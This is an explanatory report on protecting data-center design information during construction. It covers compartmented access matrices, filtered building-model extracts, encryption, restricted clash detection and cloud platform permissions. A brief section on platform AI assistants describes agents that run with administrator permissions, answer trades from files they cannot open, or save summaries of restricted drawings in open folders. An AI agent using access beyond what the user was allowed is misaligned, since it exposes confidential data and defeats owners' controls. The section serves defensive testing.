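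Late fit-out is harder in a data center than in an office building, because one hall may be running customers' servers while electricians are still working in the next. *A Customized Approach to Data Center Construction*, a post on the law-firm blog Gravel2Gavel, says that builders often hand over portions of a data center before overall commissioning, and advises the parties to settle access and security for the overlap in their contract. The owner would have to treat each hall as a small project with its own late fit-out, and clear the general trades from one hall at a time.

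### An access matrix for an invented campus

Suppose the company in the earlier grading example decides to build two data buildings with a shared electrical yard. It sorts the design information into six compartments. The site and structure compartment covers the land, floor plans, walls and steel. Power and cooling systems each have their own compartment. Network routes include the fiber ducts and the meet-me room, and security devices include cameras, alarms and access controls. The data-hall equipment compartment covers the racks, the machines in them and the customers who use them.

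"Full" in the matrix means the working drawings for the firm's task. "Interface" means only connection points, loads and reserved space. For site and structure, it also includes a floor plan with neutral room codes. "None" means no documents from the compartment, although a firm's own drawings may show an unlabeled volume that it must leave empty. The company hires the low-voltage trade directly and also hires the security designer's own specialists to install the security devices.

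| Party | Site and structure | Power | Cooling | Network routes | Security devices | Data-hall equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | Full | Interface | Interface | Interface | Interface | Interface |
| Mechanical and electrical engineer | Interface | Full | Full | Interface | Interface | Interface |
| Network designer | Interface | Interface | None | Full | Interface | Full |
| Security designer | Full | Interface | None | Interface | Full | Interface |
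| General contractor | Full | Full | Full | Interface | Interface | Interface |
| Electrical trade | Interface | Full | Interface | None | Interface | Interface |
| Mechanical trade | Interface | Interface | Full | None | None | Interface |
| Low-voltage trade | Interface | Interface | None | Full | Interface | Interface |
| Commissioning agent | Interface | Full | Full | Interface | Interface | Interface |

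Of the 54 cells, 33 are "interface", so the scheme depends heavily on the people who prepare those drawings. Several cells are also debatable.

Doors make it difficult to decide how much the architect should know about security devices. FacilitiesNet's *Building Security Design* describes an annotated floor plan, with every door and room tagged, as the cornerstone of security design, and has architects, owners, security consultants and hardware specialists work together. On this campus, the architect receives the frame size, cable entry and type of lock body for each door. The security designer keeps the plan that shows which doors belong to the same access zone and what happens when an alarm sounds. The architect will therefore know less about how people will move through the building, so the two designers will have to meet often.

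The network designer's access is the most worrying. An outline of the racks is not enough to design the cabling between servers, which depends on which machines exchange data. One firm therefore holds the full network routes and the full data-hall equipment, the two compartments most useful to someone trying to steal model weights. Using one designer for the routes outside the data hall and another for the cabling inside would help. An owner with its own network engineers could design the inside cabling in-house.

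The mechanical and electrical engineer needs each rack's load, coolant flow and connection points, but not the server maker or the customer's name. Anyone who sees these numbers can still tell which halls contain the densest equipment. But hiding them from the engineer would be dangerous, because an engineer who guesses the heat load may design a cooling system that fails.

The general contractor normally sees everything, but here, for three compartments, it receives only the interfaces. This is possible because the company contracts directly with the low-voltage trade and the security specialists. The general contractor tells them when each area is free and how much space they have, but does not check their drawings. If their work is late or does not fit, the company must resolve the problem, and the general contractor can fairly claim for the delay.

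The low-voltage trade pulls cables to the cameras, so it will know where each one goes. An interface drawing can leave out the camera model, field of view and recording arrangements, which specialists add during late fit-out. Having the low-voltage trade install the cameras too would have saved the company a contract, but it would have given one firm full details of both the network routes and the security devices.

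Commissioning is meant to span the compartments. The commissioning agent needs the full power and cooling drawings, but for security devices a written test is enough. It might state, for instance, which numbered doors should stay locked when power fails. King & Spalding explain that an owner may add commissioning to the architect's services or hire a separate professional, with a written scope in either case. A separate agent is the better choice on this campus, because an architect who also did the commissioning would have full access to the power and cooling drawings as well as the site and structure drawings.

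Access marked "full" in the matrix can be granted in stages. For example, the electrical trade could receive the drawings for one building at a time, though the shared yard that feeds both buildings will appear in each set. The matrix leaves out firms that a real campus would need, such as the rack integrator, which would require the full data-hall equipment drawings and the power and cooling connections.

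### Where the split breaks

A project can follow such a matrix closely and still circulate the restricted information through routine paperwork such as cover sheets and drawing indexes. A full index lists the title and number of every drawing, including those the recipient will never receive. File names can be just as informative. The UK Department for Education's file-naming format, for example, includes codes for function, location and discipline. These codes help staff find files, but a list of file names containing them would show an outsider which floors have security drawings and how many. Each compartment should have its own index, with numbering that leaves no gaps where drawings have been withheld.

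Shared backgrounds spread information less visibly. Designers usually draw their systems on top of a common floor plan so that everyone's walls line up. Colorado State University's *Part II*, a design standard revised in September 2026, has the university's representative supply these background drawings to the whole project team. Any room name or camera symbol on the background will therefore reach every firm. The owner should prepare a neutral background at the start and have someone check outgoing files for hidden layers and linked drawings.

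Many projects issue their specifications as one book, so the electrical trade may receive the chapter on access control along with the chapter on switchgear. Separating the chapters is easy, but they refer to each other, so an editor has to replace a reference such as "see the camera schedule" with the load or dimension that the reader needs.

Questions from site are harder to control because they arrive daily and the crew is waiting. Suppose a duct installer finds a steel box where the duct should go and sends the engineer a photograph. The quickest reply is to send everyone on the usual list a piece of the security drawing that shows what the box is for. It would be better to reply only that the duct has to pass 300 millimeters below the box. The engineer will probably need a standing rule to answer that way, since people rarely stop to consult the matrix while a crew is idle.

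All these problems recur with each round of revisions, every few weeks. A revised set often goes to everyone with a summary of the changes, and a line such as "camera moved to cover blind spot" reveals more than the drawing. Gravel2Gavel notes that a data center may change materially before completion as AI workloads, cooling technology and rack densities change, so revisions will be frequent. The owner can send each firm only the changes to its own drawings and interfaces, and keep the reasons in a separate log. Each trade still needs every revision that affects its work, because a trade that misses one will build the wrong thing. Folder permissions can enforce the distribution lists, but only if each file contains just what its recipients need.

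Security staff may arrive too late to prevent these leaks. In *Drafting a Blueprint for Security* (2016), from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, an instructor recalls being surprised to learn that security managers may not receive the drawings until most of the project is complete. By then, every firm on site has the background plan.

### What owners are known to do

Most of the methods above come from guidance or follow from how projects work. There is much less evidence of what data-center owners actually do, since they have little reason to publish their distribution rules. *Ctrl + Build* (2025), from the construction-software company Procore, says that blueprints, network diagrams and commissioning sequences pass through dozens of hands on a data-center project, and that many operators now require every builder, subcontractor and platform provider to comply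 with ISO 27001. Procore is advertising its own ISO 27001 certificate, but the requirement is believable because large owners can easily write it into a tender.

Such a requirement does not split up the drawings, because ISO 27001 does not settle whether an electrical subcontractor should have received the camera plan. Procore also says that a secure platform gives subcontractors access only to what they need, but this describes a product feature, not any owner's rules.

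Industry guidance has not filled this gap. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) includes least privilege, under which people, processes and devices get only the access their tasks require. It applies this to entering critical areas and modifying systems, and does not mention drawings. The association also recommends using fewer products and vendors to keep systems simple. Fewer vendors would mean fewer firms with copies, but each would need to see more of the design. More detailed guidance may follow. The association plans to publish best practices based on these principles, and NIST (2026) included facility construction in a session of its July workshop on AI data center security.

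One practitioner wrote on Digital Twin Hub that they had yet to see a construction project classify its information in a consistent, well-considered way. Most projects restricted everything, and people who needed a document to make a crucial decision could wait weeks or months for access. This is one person's experience of construction in general, not data centers specifically, but it suggests starting with fewer compartments than the six above. An owner without the staff to run a full matrix could separate only the security devices and network routes, which few firms need, and share the other drawings by discipline.

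## Giving each party only part of the building model

An owner can withhold a drawing by leaving the sheet out of the package. Withholding part of a building model is harder because the parts refer to each other. In an IFC file, each line describes one item and refers to other lines by number. The line for a pump refers to a line for its position, which refers to more lines for directions and coordinates. According to *FLOORA* (2026), a paper on language models for architectural design, the route from an element to a single point in its shape can pass through tens or hundreds of references and span thousands of lines. If the owner deletes the lines for an alarm panel, other lines may still refer to them, and the file may then fail to open. The owner could avoid these broken references by keeping every line that another line refers to, but that may leave the panel in the file.

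A model can also store the same kind of fact in several places. IFC offers forty ways to assign a material to an object, according to *Proposal for a Modern Foundation for a Data-Driven Built Environment* (van Berlo, Krijnen and colleagues, 2026). A designer might record a pump's maker on the pump itself or on a type that 60 pumps share. If the maker's name is on the type, a filter that removes it only from individual pumps would leave it in the file.

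Owners should assume that recipients can find anything left in a file, even though the format is hard to read. Values often appear without labels, so a newcomer may struggle to tell a door's name from other text. But *LLM-assisted Graph-RAG Information Extraction from IFC Data* (2025) describes a method that turns the file into a graph of linked objects and uses a language model to answer questions about it.

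### Ways to divide a model

The simplest approach is to keep each discipline's model separate and let only the coordinator link them. The electrical engineer's file never contains the camera wiring, so nobody has to remove it. But each model still covers the whole site, as drawings split by discipline do, and designers often ask for each other's models to use as a background.

Sub-model extraction copies selected objects from a larger model. The selection usually follows a model view definition, a machine-readable list of the objects and data that an exchange should contain. A definition might specify all pipes and pumps on one floor, with their sizes and connections.

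Object-level rules control who can open each object in the building model. Under role-based access control, permissions depend on a person's job on the project. Under attribute-based control, they also depend on facts such as the date, the building or the status of the design, so a cooling contractor could open the pump objects for one building only while working there.

An owner can also alter objects before sharing them, by removing properties such as maker and rating or by replacing a detailed shape with a plain box. Alternatively, each firm can keep its model on its own server and release only certain objects, or a project can store everything together and encrypt the sensitive parts so that only certain parties can read them.

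### Matching the model to the task

*Multi-model-based Access Control in Construction Projects* (Hilbert, Scherer and Araujo, 2012) proposed rules that would give each person a version of the project's models suited to their current task. The rules build on a container format that holds several models, such as those of the building, its costs and the construction site, and a separate file of links between them. A link might connect a wall to the task of pouring its concrete. When the system leaves a model out of the container, it also has to remove the links to that model.

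Researchers on a related German project defined seven templates for different tasks. Each template lists the models a recipient gets and grades their detail from 0 to 1. A firm invited to bid would receive the building model at 0.5, two other models at 0.1, and no cost or construction site model, which is close to the limited bid set an owner might prepare by hand. By contract signing, every model except the construction site model would be at full detail.

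When someone requests a model, the system first determines their current role from their possible roles and the situation. It checks their identity and the rules that apply, then looks up the permissions their task requires. It finds the template for that task and collects each model at the right level of detail, simplifying a more detailed version if necessary. The requester receives a container with only those models. The rules can also stop a person from approving a plan they drew up themselves.

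If the system finds no template for a task, it can be set either to refuse access or to send everything unfiltered. The rules treat a permission as valid unless a restriction blocks it, so a forgotten restriction would leave a sensitive object open. An owner would want the system to refuse access by default in both cases.

Hilbert and colleagues did not test the design on a building model or measure its performance. Most of the templates and the main parts of the filtering service were still under development, and they called the approach "only roughly sketched". They also left the problem of splitting shapes to another project. For example, if a pipe runs through two compartments, the software has to split it or give one contractor the whole pipe.

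### Keeping each firm's data on its own server

The Dresden design relies on a central platform to find and filter the models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a system in which each firm runs its own server, described in *A Multi-Server Information-Sharing Environment for Cross-Party Collaboration on A Private Cloud* (2024). The paper appeared online in 2024, but the newest work it cites is from 2016, so the system and its timings probably date from around then.

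Each firm labels its objects as private, shared or external. Private objects stay on its server, shared objects are available to other firms, and external objects are copies it has received. A global controller records where each shared object is, who owns it and who may use it, but does not store the objects themselves. Every object has one owner at a time, and only the owner can edit it. After an edit, the other firms' copies update automatically.

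Model view definitions determine what each firm receives. The software checks the building model's objects against the definition's rules and builds a sub-model from those that match. Zhang and colleagues found that this could lose the relationships between objects. If a firm asks for the task named "Zone B" and for columns, a literal filter returns every column in the building without showing which ones belong to the task. An improved filter returns only the columns related to that task and keeps the relationships, which protects more information and makes the sub-model more useful.

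They tested the system on data from the new airport terminal in Kunming, China, with 435,400 square meters of floor space. In a laboratory, they set up servers for six parties, using 31 virtual machines in all, and loaded the terminal's models. The table shows how many objects each party received from others and how much data its server then held.

| Party | Objects received from others | Data on its server |
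|---|---|---|
| Owner | 2,684,609 | 98.3 GB |
| Mechanical and electrical general contractor | 2,283,040 | 82.1 GB |
| Low-voltage contractor | 42,277 | 8.5 GB |
| Baggage systems contractor | 27,288 | 3.5 GB |
| BIM consultants | 0 | 53.4 GB |
| Operation and maintenance firm | 2,684,609 | 131.5 GB |

The baggage contractor received about 1 percent as many objects as the owner, so dividing the model worked well for a firm with a narrow task. The mechanical and electrical general contractor received 85 percent as many because its task was broad, and better software would not have changed what it needed to know. The BIM consultants received nothing because they had produced most of the design themselves.

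In another test, the researchers extracted the interior drainage system for one region of two basement floors. The system had 6,878 physical components, but the file needed 2,016,579 objects to describe them, about 293 per component, which is too many for anyone to check by reading. Speed was less of a problem. The new method took 9.5 to 14.5 seconds on three smaller extractions, compared with 10.4 to 34.7 seconds for an earlier method.

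In these tests, the researchers checked whether firms received the data they needed, but not whether firms could work out what the system had withheld. They used only their own software because they lacked commercial tools that could import, process and export IFC models consistently. They acknowledged that the controller could threaten privacy and suggested putting it on the owner's server. This is sensible for a data center, since the owner is entitled to the whole design.

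Merging an edited sub-model back into the main model can delete connections that the owner hid for security. The software has to distinguish objects a contractor deleted from objects the contractor never received, so Zhang and colleagues require an explicit deletion mark. But if two objects come back without the one-to-one relationship that joined them, the software deletes that relationship from the main model, even if the owner had hidden it from the contractor. The merging rules therefore need an exception for anything the owner removed on purpose.

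### Newer designs

The most important successor may be the next version of IFC. Van Berlo and colleagues propose storing a model in layers that different people can own and keep in different places. One file might hold a wall's shape, another its materials and a third the fire engineer's requirements. All three use the same identifier for the wall, so software can combine them. An owner could withhold the materials by not sending that file. Van Berlo and colleagues list confidentiality as one reason to give people access to only part of a model. Their example is an engineer who needs to see the architect's walls but not the finishes.

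Layers would also make updates smaller. With today's IFC, changing one property in a 7.91-megabyte sample file meant sending the whole file again, while in the proposed format the change took 0.0004 megabytes. That would make it easier to send each contractor only the changes to its own part. But layers do not control who can open them, and the proposal leaves authentication to a later programming interface. The standards bodies may also still change the format.

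In *A CDE Ecosystem for the Architecture, Engineering & Construction (AECO) Sector*, Doe, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that exchanges individual changes between firms. They simulated an architect and two building-services engineers working on a two-story duplex. One engineer published a change, the other merged it, and the architect used a central server to check whether the change had caused a clash. The prototype showed that the exchange works on a small model, but Doe and colleagues did not measure its speed, cost or error rate. They aimed to connect different systems and said that security needed more research. The prototype stored the server's username and password in its source code.

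Other designs are still mostly proposals. Di Martino, Graziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributed Cloud based Architecture for Managing BIM Document Flows*, propose separate components for checking models, detecting clashes and granting access by role, but report no tests. They point out that administrators usually work for one of the firms on the project and may have a conflict of interest. *ConSolid* keeps each firm's data in its own vault and generates "virtual views" from the data the requester is allowed to see.

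### Encrypting parts of a model

Attribute-based encryption can enforce access rules even if the storage provider is dishonest. *Traceable Attribute-Based Encryption Scheme Using BIM Collaborative Design* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a designer encrypts a file with an ordinary key and uploads it. The designer then encrypts that key under a policy, such as "cooling contractor and Building 1", and records the encrypted key on a blockchain, a shared ledger that participants cannot secretly alter. Only someone whose own key has attributes that satisfy the policy can decrypt the file.

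Each cryptographic operation took 2.3 to 18.8 milliseconds, so encryption should add well under a second to opening a file under a short policy. The owner has to trust a central authority, which issues the keys and can trace a leaked key to its holder. Liu and colleagues say that quantum computers could eventually break this type of encryption, and that users who lose their keys have to register again.

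A project could encrypt selected objects by putting each compartment in a separate file with its own policy. Designers of mechanical products have tried finer divisions. *A Novel Attribute-Based Encryption Approach with Integrity Verification for CAD Assembly Models* describes earlier methods that encrypt each level of an assembly with a different key, so that different users can open different parts. In a building model, a project could encrypt a pump's maker and rating but leave its shape readable.

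Blockchains create a confidentiality problem because all members can normally read what is on them. *Confidentiality-minded framework for blockchain-based BIM design collaboration* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds access controls to a blockchain and reports acceptable delays and storage requirements in an example design.

Encryption is most useful against a cloud provider or a thief who copies the stored files, but it does not stop a contractor with a valid key from passing on the decrypted model. It also interferes with clash detection, because ordinary software cannot compare encrypted shapes. The coordinator therefore needs keys to every shape, though not necessarily to the properties.

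### A cooling contractor's sub-model

Suppose the company building the two-building campus hires a contractor to install the cooling pipes in the first building. Under the earlier access matrix, this contractor gets the full cooling design and only the interfaces to most other systems. The company's coordinator starts with the federated model, selects the first building, and treats each kind of object as follows.

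| In the federated model | In the contractor's sub-model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, pipes, valves and heat exchangers | Kept with makers, ratings and connections | The contractor installs them. |
| Walls, floors and columns | Kept as shapes, with neutral room codes | Pipes have to pass through or hang from them. |
| Pump power supplies | Kept as connection points with voltage and load | The contractor has to match each pump to its supply. |
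| Switchgear and batteries | Replaced by plain volumes | Pipes must stay clear of them. |
| Server racks | Replaced by plain volumes with coolant connections | The contractor connects the pipes but does not need the machine type or customer. |
| Power and network cable trays | Replaced by unlabeled reserved volumes | Pipes must not occupy the space. |
| Cameras, card readers and their wiring | Removed, or merged into a reserved volume where a pipe could hit them | The contractor does not work on them. |
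| Circuits upstream of the pumps | Removed | They show which supplies are separate. |
| Comments, authors' names and links to other documents | Removed | They can describe withheld systems. |

The coordinator then looks for references from kept objects to removed ones. For example, a pump might have a control connection to a panel in the security compartment. Deleting only the panel would leave a broken reference, so the coordinator replaces the panel with a neutral connection point that shows the cable type and position. The coordinator also checks shared types and property sets, since these can bring a removed object's details back into the file.

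A plain volume can still reveal the device it replaces, because a tight box around a camera has almost the same size and shape as the camera. A larger reserved zone that covers several devices reveals less, but it leaves less room for pipes, and a crowded corridor above a data hall may have little to spare.

### What the sub-model still reveals

Gaps in the sub-model can reveal what was left out. If pipes bend around an empty space, the contractor can tell that something is there. A long reserved volume that links one small room to the edge of the building probably holds cables, and a room with unusually large reserved zones is probably important. The coordinator can reduce these clues by using standard sizes for reserved zones and including some spare space. Removing the zones would hide more, but the contractor would then run pipes through the cable trays.

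Firms can use shared identifiers to recombine their separate parts of the model. IFC gives major objects an identifier that stays the same when they move between files. If the cooling and electrical contractors receive the same pump with the same identifier, they can match their two files and see how its power and cooling fit together. The layered format would rely on this matching. To prevent it, a coordinator can give each recipient different identifiers and keep a private list of which ones correspond. This makes updates harder, because the coordinator has to maintain the list through every revision, and it doesn't stop two firms from matching objects by position.

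The connections in a model show how a system behaves. The contractor needs to know which pumps are backups and which valves isolate each branch, and can work out from this which parts of the cooling system have no spare. Filtering out that information would make the installation unsafe, so the owner can only limit it to fewer people or fewer buildings.

The contractor can sometimes calculate a property that the coordinator has removed from the sub-model. If the sub-model still gives the water flow and temperatures for a row of racks, the contractor can estimate the row's power, so the coordinator gains little by hiding the electrical rating. For example, water that flows at 10 liters per second and warms by 10 degrees Celsius carries away about 420 kilowatts.

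A series of sub-models can also reveal withheld information, even if each one is harmless alone. The contractor might receive one version with a reserved zone and a later version in which that zone is half a meter longer. Comparing them would show that a withheld system had changed, and perhaps roughly when. The owner's check for aggregation therefore has to cover earlier versions too.

### Clash detection that returns only conflicts

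The cooling contractor still needs to know whether its pipes will hit anything. In the usual workflow described by buildingSMART International, the organization that maintains IFC, the coordinator reports each relevant conflict in the federated model as an issue. The contractor doesn't need to open the federated model for this, so the coordinator could be the only person with access to it and send each firm a list of the conflicts that involve its own objects.

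For this to work, the reports must also be limited. buildingSMART International says firms working in separate environments can exchange issues as BCF files, a standard format for comments about models. According to a review cited by Doe and colleagues, these files can link the discussion to viewpoints and element identifiers. A standard report might therefore show the hidden object in an image and give its identifier. A restricted report would give only the contractor's own pipe and the distance it has to move, as would a careful answer to a question from site.

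The coordinator does not need every detail either. Spatial's *What Is Clash Detection*, from a maker of 3D software components, says that a check often begins with bounding boxes, simple boxes that each enclose one object. If two boxes do not overlap, the objects inside cannot touch. Firms could send only the boxes for the first check and provide exact shapes where the boxes overlap. But the boxes produce false alarms because they also enclose empty space. A pipe 20 centimeters wide that runs diagonally across an area of three by four meters covers about one square meter, but its box covers all twelve.

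Even a report limited to "clash" or "no clash" reveals something about the hidden object. The contractor can learn from one answer that something occupies a certain space. Each further answer can at best halve the number of possible positions, so ten answers could in principle narrow 1,024 positions to one. An honest contractor may collect that many answers about a crowded ceiling during ordinary design work. Reports that include the required clearance reveal the object's position even faster.

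The coordinator can run checks on a fixed schedule instead of on demand, and look into repeated submissions that make no sense as design changes. For a congested area, it is often better to give the contractor a generous permitted route at the start. This reveals the outline of the reserved space once, but avoids a long series of reports that would reveal its contents more precisely. It also saves the contractor several rounds of redesign.

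In theory, firms could detect clashes without trusting a coordinator. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other that data. *A Secure Two-Party Computation Protocol for Intersection Detection between Two Convex Hulls* (2020) describes how two parties can find out whether their three-dimensional shapes overlap. The protocol works on convex shapes, which have no hollows or inward bends, and the paper suggests uses in the military and robotics, not in buildings.

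A data center would be a difficult case. Software would have to break bent pipes and cable trays into convex pieces, and two models of 10,000 pieces each would have 100 million possible pairs. Ordinary software skips most pairs by comparing bounding boxes, but comparing the boxes openly would show roughly where everything is. *Privacy-Preserving Data-Oblivious Geometric Algorithms for Geographic Data* (2010) warns that a common way of building secure computations can greatly increase time and storage, and that these methods do not hide what the parties can infer from the result. The contractor could still learn from repeated answers, and there would be no coordinator to notice a suspicious pattern.

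### What an owner can use now

Separate discipline models and coordinator-run clash detection are ordinary practice, so an owner can require them in a contract today. Software for extracting sub-models is also available outside research labs. BIMserver, the open-source server that Doe and colleagues used, can query, filter and merge IFC models and check them for clashes. These tools were built mainly for coordination, so the owner still has to write the security rules and check the results.

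Some commercial software features happen to limit what firms exchange. Trimble's *Clash detection in BIM projects* describes a tool that lets a building-services engineer ask the structural engineer for an opening where a pipe or duct crosses a wall. The engineer can then load the reply into the model. The request could serve as an interface drawing for that opening. However, Trimble presents the tool as a way to avoid collisions, not to protect information, and its users may well have each other's full models open.

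The more ambitious approaches, including automatic selection by task, attribute-based encryption and secure clash detection, remain prototypes or proposals. Das, Tao and Cheng found in *BIM security* (2021) that suitable security technologies existed in research and on the market, but that collaborative BIM platforms had not adapted them for this purpose. LSCM, a Hong Kong research center, said in its talk announcement *Security-Minded CDE for Building Data Management Using Distributed Ledger Technology* that there was no standard method for separating sensitive building data from the related data around it. Fakour, Jaud and Poirier report in *Exploring the Possibility of Integrating Digital Signatures* (2025) that firms still typically exchange whole files.

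An owner who is considering a product should test the exported file as well as the view on screen, because a program may hide an object from the display and still include it in the export. In an afternoon, the owner can put invented names in the restricted parts of a test model, export the cooling contractor's version, and search that file in a different program. If any of the names turn up, the filter has failed.

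## Permissions on cloud platforms for construction documents

Filtering a sub-model doesn't protect it if it is stored in a folder that everyone can open. In a common data environment, the owner's access matrix becomes a set of permissions that control who may view, download, change or share each file. These permissions work only while the file stays on the platform, but design programs and site crews regularly need copies elsewhere.

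### One drawing's path through a platform

Suppose the company with the two-building campus stores its documents in Autodesk Forma, a construction platform from the maker of the Revit and AutoCAD design programs. Autodesk (2026) renamed the platform's products in March. The document store, which many contracts still call Autodesk Docs, became Forma Data Management, and BIM Collaborate Pro became Forma Design Collaboration. Under the company's matrix, four firms need the one-line diagram of the first building: the mechanical and electrical engineer, the general contractor, the electrical trade and the commissioning agent.

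Autodesk's *Forma and Fusion* describes folder permission levels that run from viewing, through creating and editing, to full management. At the "create" level, an engineer can upload a diagram and later replace it with new versions, but cannot delete the folder. Autodesk's *Folder Permissions* describes an additional upload-only level in BIM 360, an older product, that lets a firm submit documents without seeing what else is in the folder. That would suit a specialist who only has to hand in fabrication drawings. The platform never controls the original file on the engineer's own computers.

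Autodesk says that since May 2026, Forma's review reports have listed everyone who was eligible to take part in each completed review step, as well as those who did. An owner can use the report to spot reviews that were open to more people than necessary.

Issuing the diagram means putting it in a folder that other firms can open, and that folder's permissions are easy to get wrong because two Forma tools can set them. Autodesk's *Member Folder Permissions* warns that settings in Design Collaboration can overwrite those in Data Management, including when someone creates a new team. It also says that a team member with edit rights in Design Collaboration can view and download files from the project's global shared folder. If the company issued the diagram there, the network designer's staff could download it because they have edit rights for their own models. The diagram needs a separate folder,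 and someone has to recheck that folder's permissions whenever the project adds a team.

A person with view-only access can read the diagram in a web browser but cannot download it, though they can still photograph the screen. In Desktop Connector, the Autodesk program that shows cloud folders on a computer, they cannot open the file but can see the names of all the files in the folder. Those names, like drawing indexes, may reveal a good deal.

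View-only access works for an inspector or an estimator, but often not for a designer. Autodesk explains that AutoCAD Plant 3D, a piping design program, requires download permission because it must copy files to the user's computer before displaying them. In a training video, Autodesk says that users also need download rights to link a Revit model. The firms that do the most detailed work will therefore nearly always hold copies. Anyone with download rights can copy a file to an ordinary folder outside Desktop Connector, where the platform no longer controls it.

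Withdrawing permission does not remove copies a firm has already downloaded. When an administrator changes a folder's permissions, Desktop Connector changes only whether the files on each user's computer are read-only, without moving or deleting their contents. The company should assume that a firm keeps every version it has downloaded.

Permissions also need to cover tablets used on site. Forma's mobile app can open a drawing in the mobile version of AutoCAD, which first checks that the user has access. But crews can also store specifications on a tablet for places without a signal, such as basements and plant rooms. The platform cannot check permissions on an offline tablet, so the company needs contract terms on screen locks, lost tablets and remote erasure.

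Drawings can also leave a project through export or transfer. Forma's May 2026 release lets connected software export up to 1,000 published sheets as a PDF, optionally with comments and photographs. Forma's Bridge feature sends files to another project and can then send the same selection to more projects. Both save time in routine work, but a single PDF of 1,000 sheets could recombine drawings that took months to divide carefully into packages. The receiving project's administrators decide who can open files sent through Bridge.

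### How the platforms differ

Forma's main rivals have similar features but organize permissions differently. Procore began as a tool for contractors, Bentley's ProjectWise is common on large engineering projects, and SharePoint is Microsoft's general system for storing office files.

| Platform | How an owner restricts a drawing | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Autodesk Forma | By folder, for a person, role or company | Two tools can change the same permissions |
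| Procore | Mainly by tool, such as drawings or documents, for each person | Access to a tool may cover more files than the task requires |
| Bentley ProjectWise | By folder or document, and by stage in a workflow | Moving a drawing to the next stage can change who sees it |
| SharePoint | By site, library, folder or file | A sharing link can give access that the folder plan did not intend |

ProjectWise's workflow stages fit construction well because a drawing can stay with the design team until someone approves it. SharePoint offers finer control over individual files, including settings that block downloads, but it has no built-in structure for trades or design packages, so the owner has to create one.

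All four platforms give outside firms access, since a construction platform would be useless without them. With single sign-on, people log in through their employer's account system, and they lose access to the platform when the employer closes their account. This works well for the owner's own staff, but for a cabling firm's staff it depends on how quickly a small company's office manager closes accounts. A thief who steals one of these logins may also get into several systems.

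Some services let the customer hold the encryption keys, an option Microsoft sells for SharePoint. The customer can make the stored files unreadable by withdrawing the keys, which is useful at the end of a contract or after a dispute. But the service has to decrypt a drawing to display or search it, so while the keys are in use, they do not keep the files from the platform or from an intruder with a valid login.

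Several vendors sell separate versions of their construction platforms for US government work. The usual credential is authorization under FedRAMP, a federal program that assesses the security of cloud services, and most construction platforms aim for its Moderate level. Autodesk obtained Moderate authorization in 2024 for its document store and design collaboration tool. It has since announced plans to seek authorization for its site-management, quantity and estimating tools, but its government product page still lists only the original two. Procore has also announced Moderate authorization for its government version. Oracle (2026) lists the same level for Aconex for Defense, and InEight (2026) describes its document product as "Certified at Class C (Moderate)", a newer wording that owners will see more often in tenders.

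A private data-center owner may not be able to buy the government versions. Autodesk sells its version to public bodies, government contractors and critical infrastructure entities under presidential directive PPD-21. The directive's sectors include information technology, so an operator might qualify, but it would have to certify its eligibility. Customers who use tokens pay 1.5 times the commercial rate for shared work on Revit models. The government version also lacks site-management tools, so crews will probably send their questions, with pieces of drawings attached, through some other system.

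Even for an eligible owner, a FedRAMP assessment covers how the operator runs the service. It does not cover whom the owner allows to see each drawing, such as whether a painting firm has access to the fiber routes.

### AI search

Construction platforms now include AI assistants that search project files and answer questions about them. Forma has the Autodesk Assistant, and Procore has introduced agents, including Deep Search, that analyze drawings, specifications and photographs together. Such a tool normally indexes everything in the project, so it respects permissions only if, before composing an answer, it removes material the user isn't allowed to see. Microsoft designed its Copilot assistant to do this, using only files the user can already open.

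That rule is necessary but not sufficient, because an assistant that follows it will still find every file that somebody shared too widely by mistake. Before such assistants, an electrical drawing in the wrong folder might have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew to look there. Now an employee who asks which equipment supplies a certain room may receive the drawing in seconds, without meaning to find anything sensitive.

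An AI assistant also makes it easier to combine information across documents. A person with access to 400 individually harmless documents would need days to combine them, but an assistant can do much of that work in one answer. The owner should therefore include questions to the assistant when testing what an outsider could infer from the general documents.

Agents that act on their own need more care. An agent that runs with the permissions of the administrator who set it up may answer a trade's question from files the trade cannot open, or save a summary of restricted drawings in an open folder. The owner should ask the maker which user's permissions each agent runs with, then check the maker's answer by asking the agent, from a trade's account, about an invented fact that appears only in a restricted file.

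### Where permissions fail

Subfolders normally inherit the permissions of the folder that contains them, which is convenient but often causes trouble. In BIM 360, an administrator can make a subfolder more open than its parent but never stricter, and Autodesk's *Creating teams, adding members, setting permissions* gives the same rule for BIM Collaborate Pro. An owner therefore has to put a locked folder of camera plans beside an open folder of drawings, not inside it. Trimble's *Folder Access and Security* describes another product, in which making a folder public opens all its subfolders to every contact on the project.

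Bulk changes can cause similar accidents. Oracle's *Add or Modify Multiple Folder Permissions* warns that setting permissions on several folders at once overwrites any permissions the selected users already had. An administrator who wants to grant one more right on 30 folders might therefore restore access that a colleague had deliberately reduced.

A person may also have access individually, through a role and through a company all at once. The presenter of Autodesk's training video says that working out why someone can open a folder can then get "a little bit messy". Removing the person's individual access does not keep them out if their company still has access.

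Granting permissions by company saves a lot of administration, but it also gives access to people who join the company later. If the electrical contractor has access to the one-line diagram, so does everyone the firm adds to the project next year. Forma can now store companies and their permissions in a project template and copy them into each new project. An owner who builds one data center after another could easily give last year's cabling firm access to this year's site before choosing a cabling firm for it. Autodesk's *Assign permissions to Construction Cloud project folders* describes a safer default, in which an administrator has to give newly invited members permission to the folders.

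Accounts also stay active after a firm's work ends. If a trade contractor finishes in March and nobody tells the administrator, its eight logins stay active until handover. Setting an end date for each firm's access, based on the construction schedule, would remove most of these accounts automatically. People whose work runs late would occasionally be locked out, which is a nuisance but easy to fix.

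Links between files give administrators a reason to widen access. When one drawing refers to another in a folder the user cannot open, the link breaks and an error appears. Autodesk suggests, as one solution, giving the user view and download rights to the restricted folders, which restores the link by removing the restriction. It would be better to publish a neutral background or interface drawing in an open folder and link to that, though somebody then has to keep it up to date.

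The most serious weakness is probably project administrators' broad access. In Forma, every folder below the top level inherits the administrators' permissions, according to Autodesk. According to Trimble's *Folder Permissions*, ordinary users can't open a folder set to "No Access", but project administrators can still view, download, move and delete its contents. BIM 360's "folder control" level also lets a person add members and change permissions within a folder, so an owner who grants it widely lets many people decide who has access.

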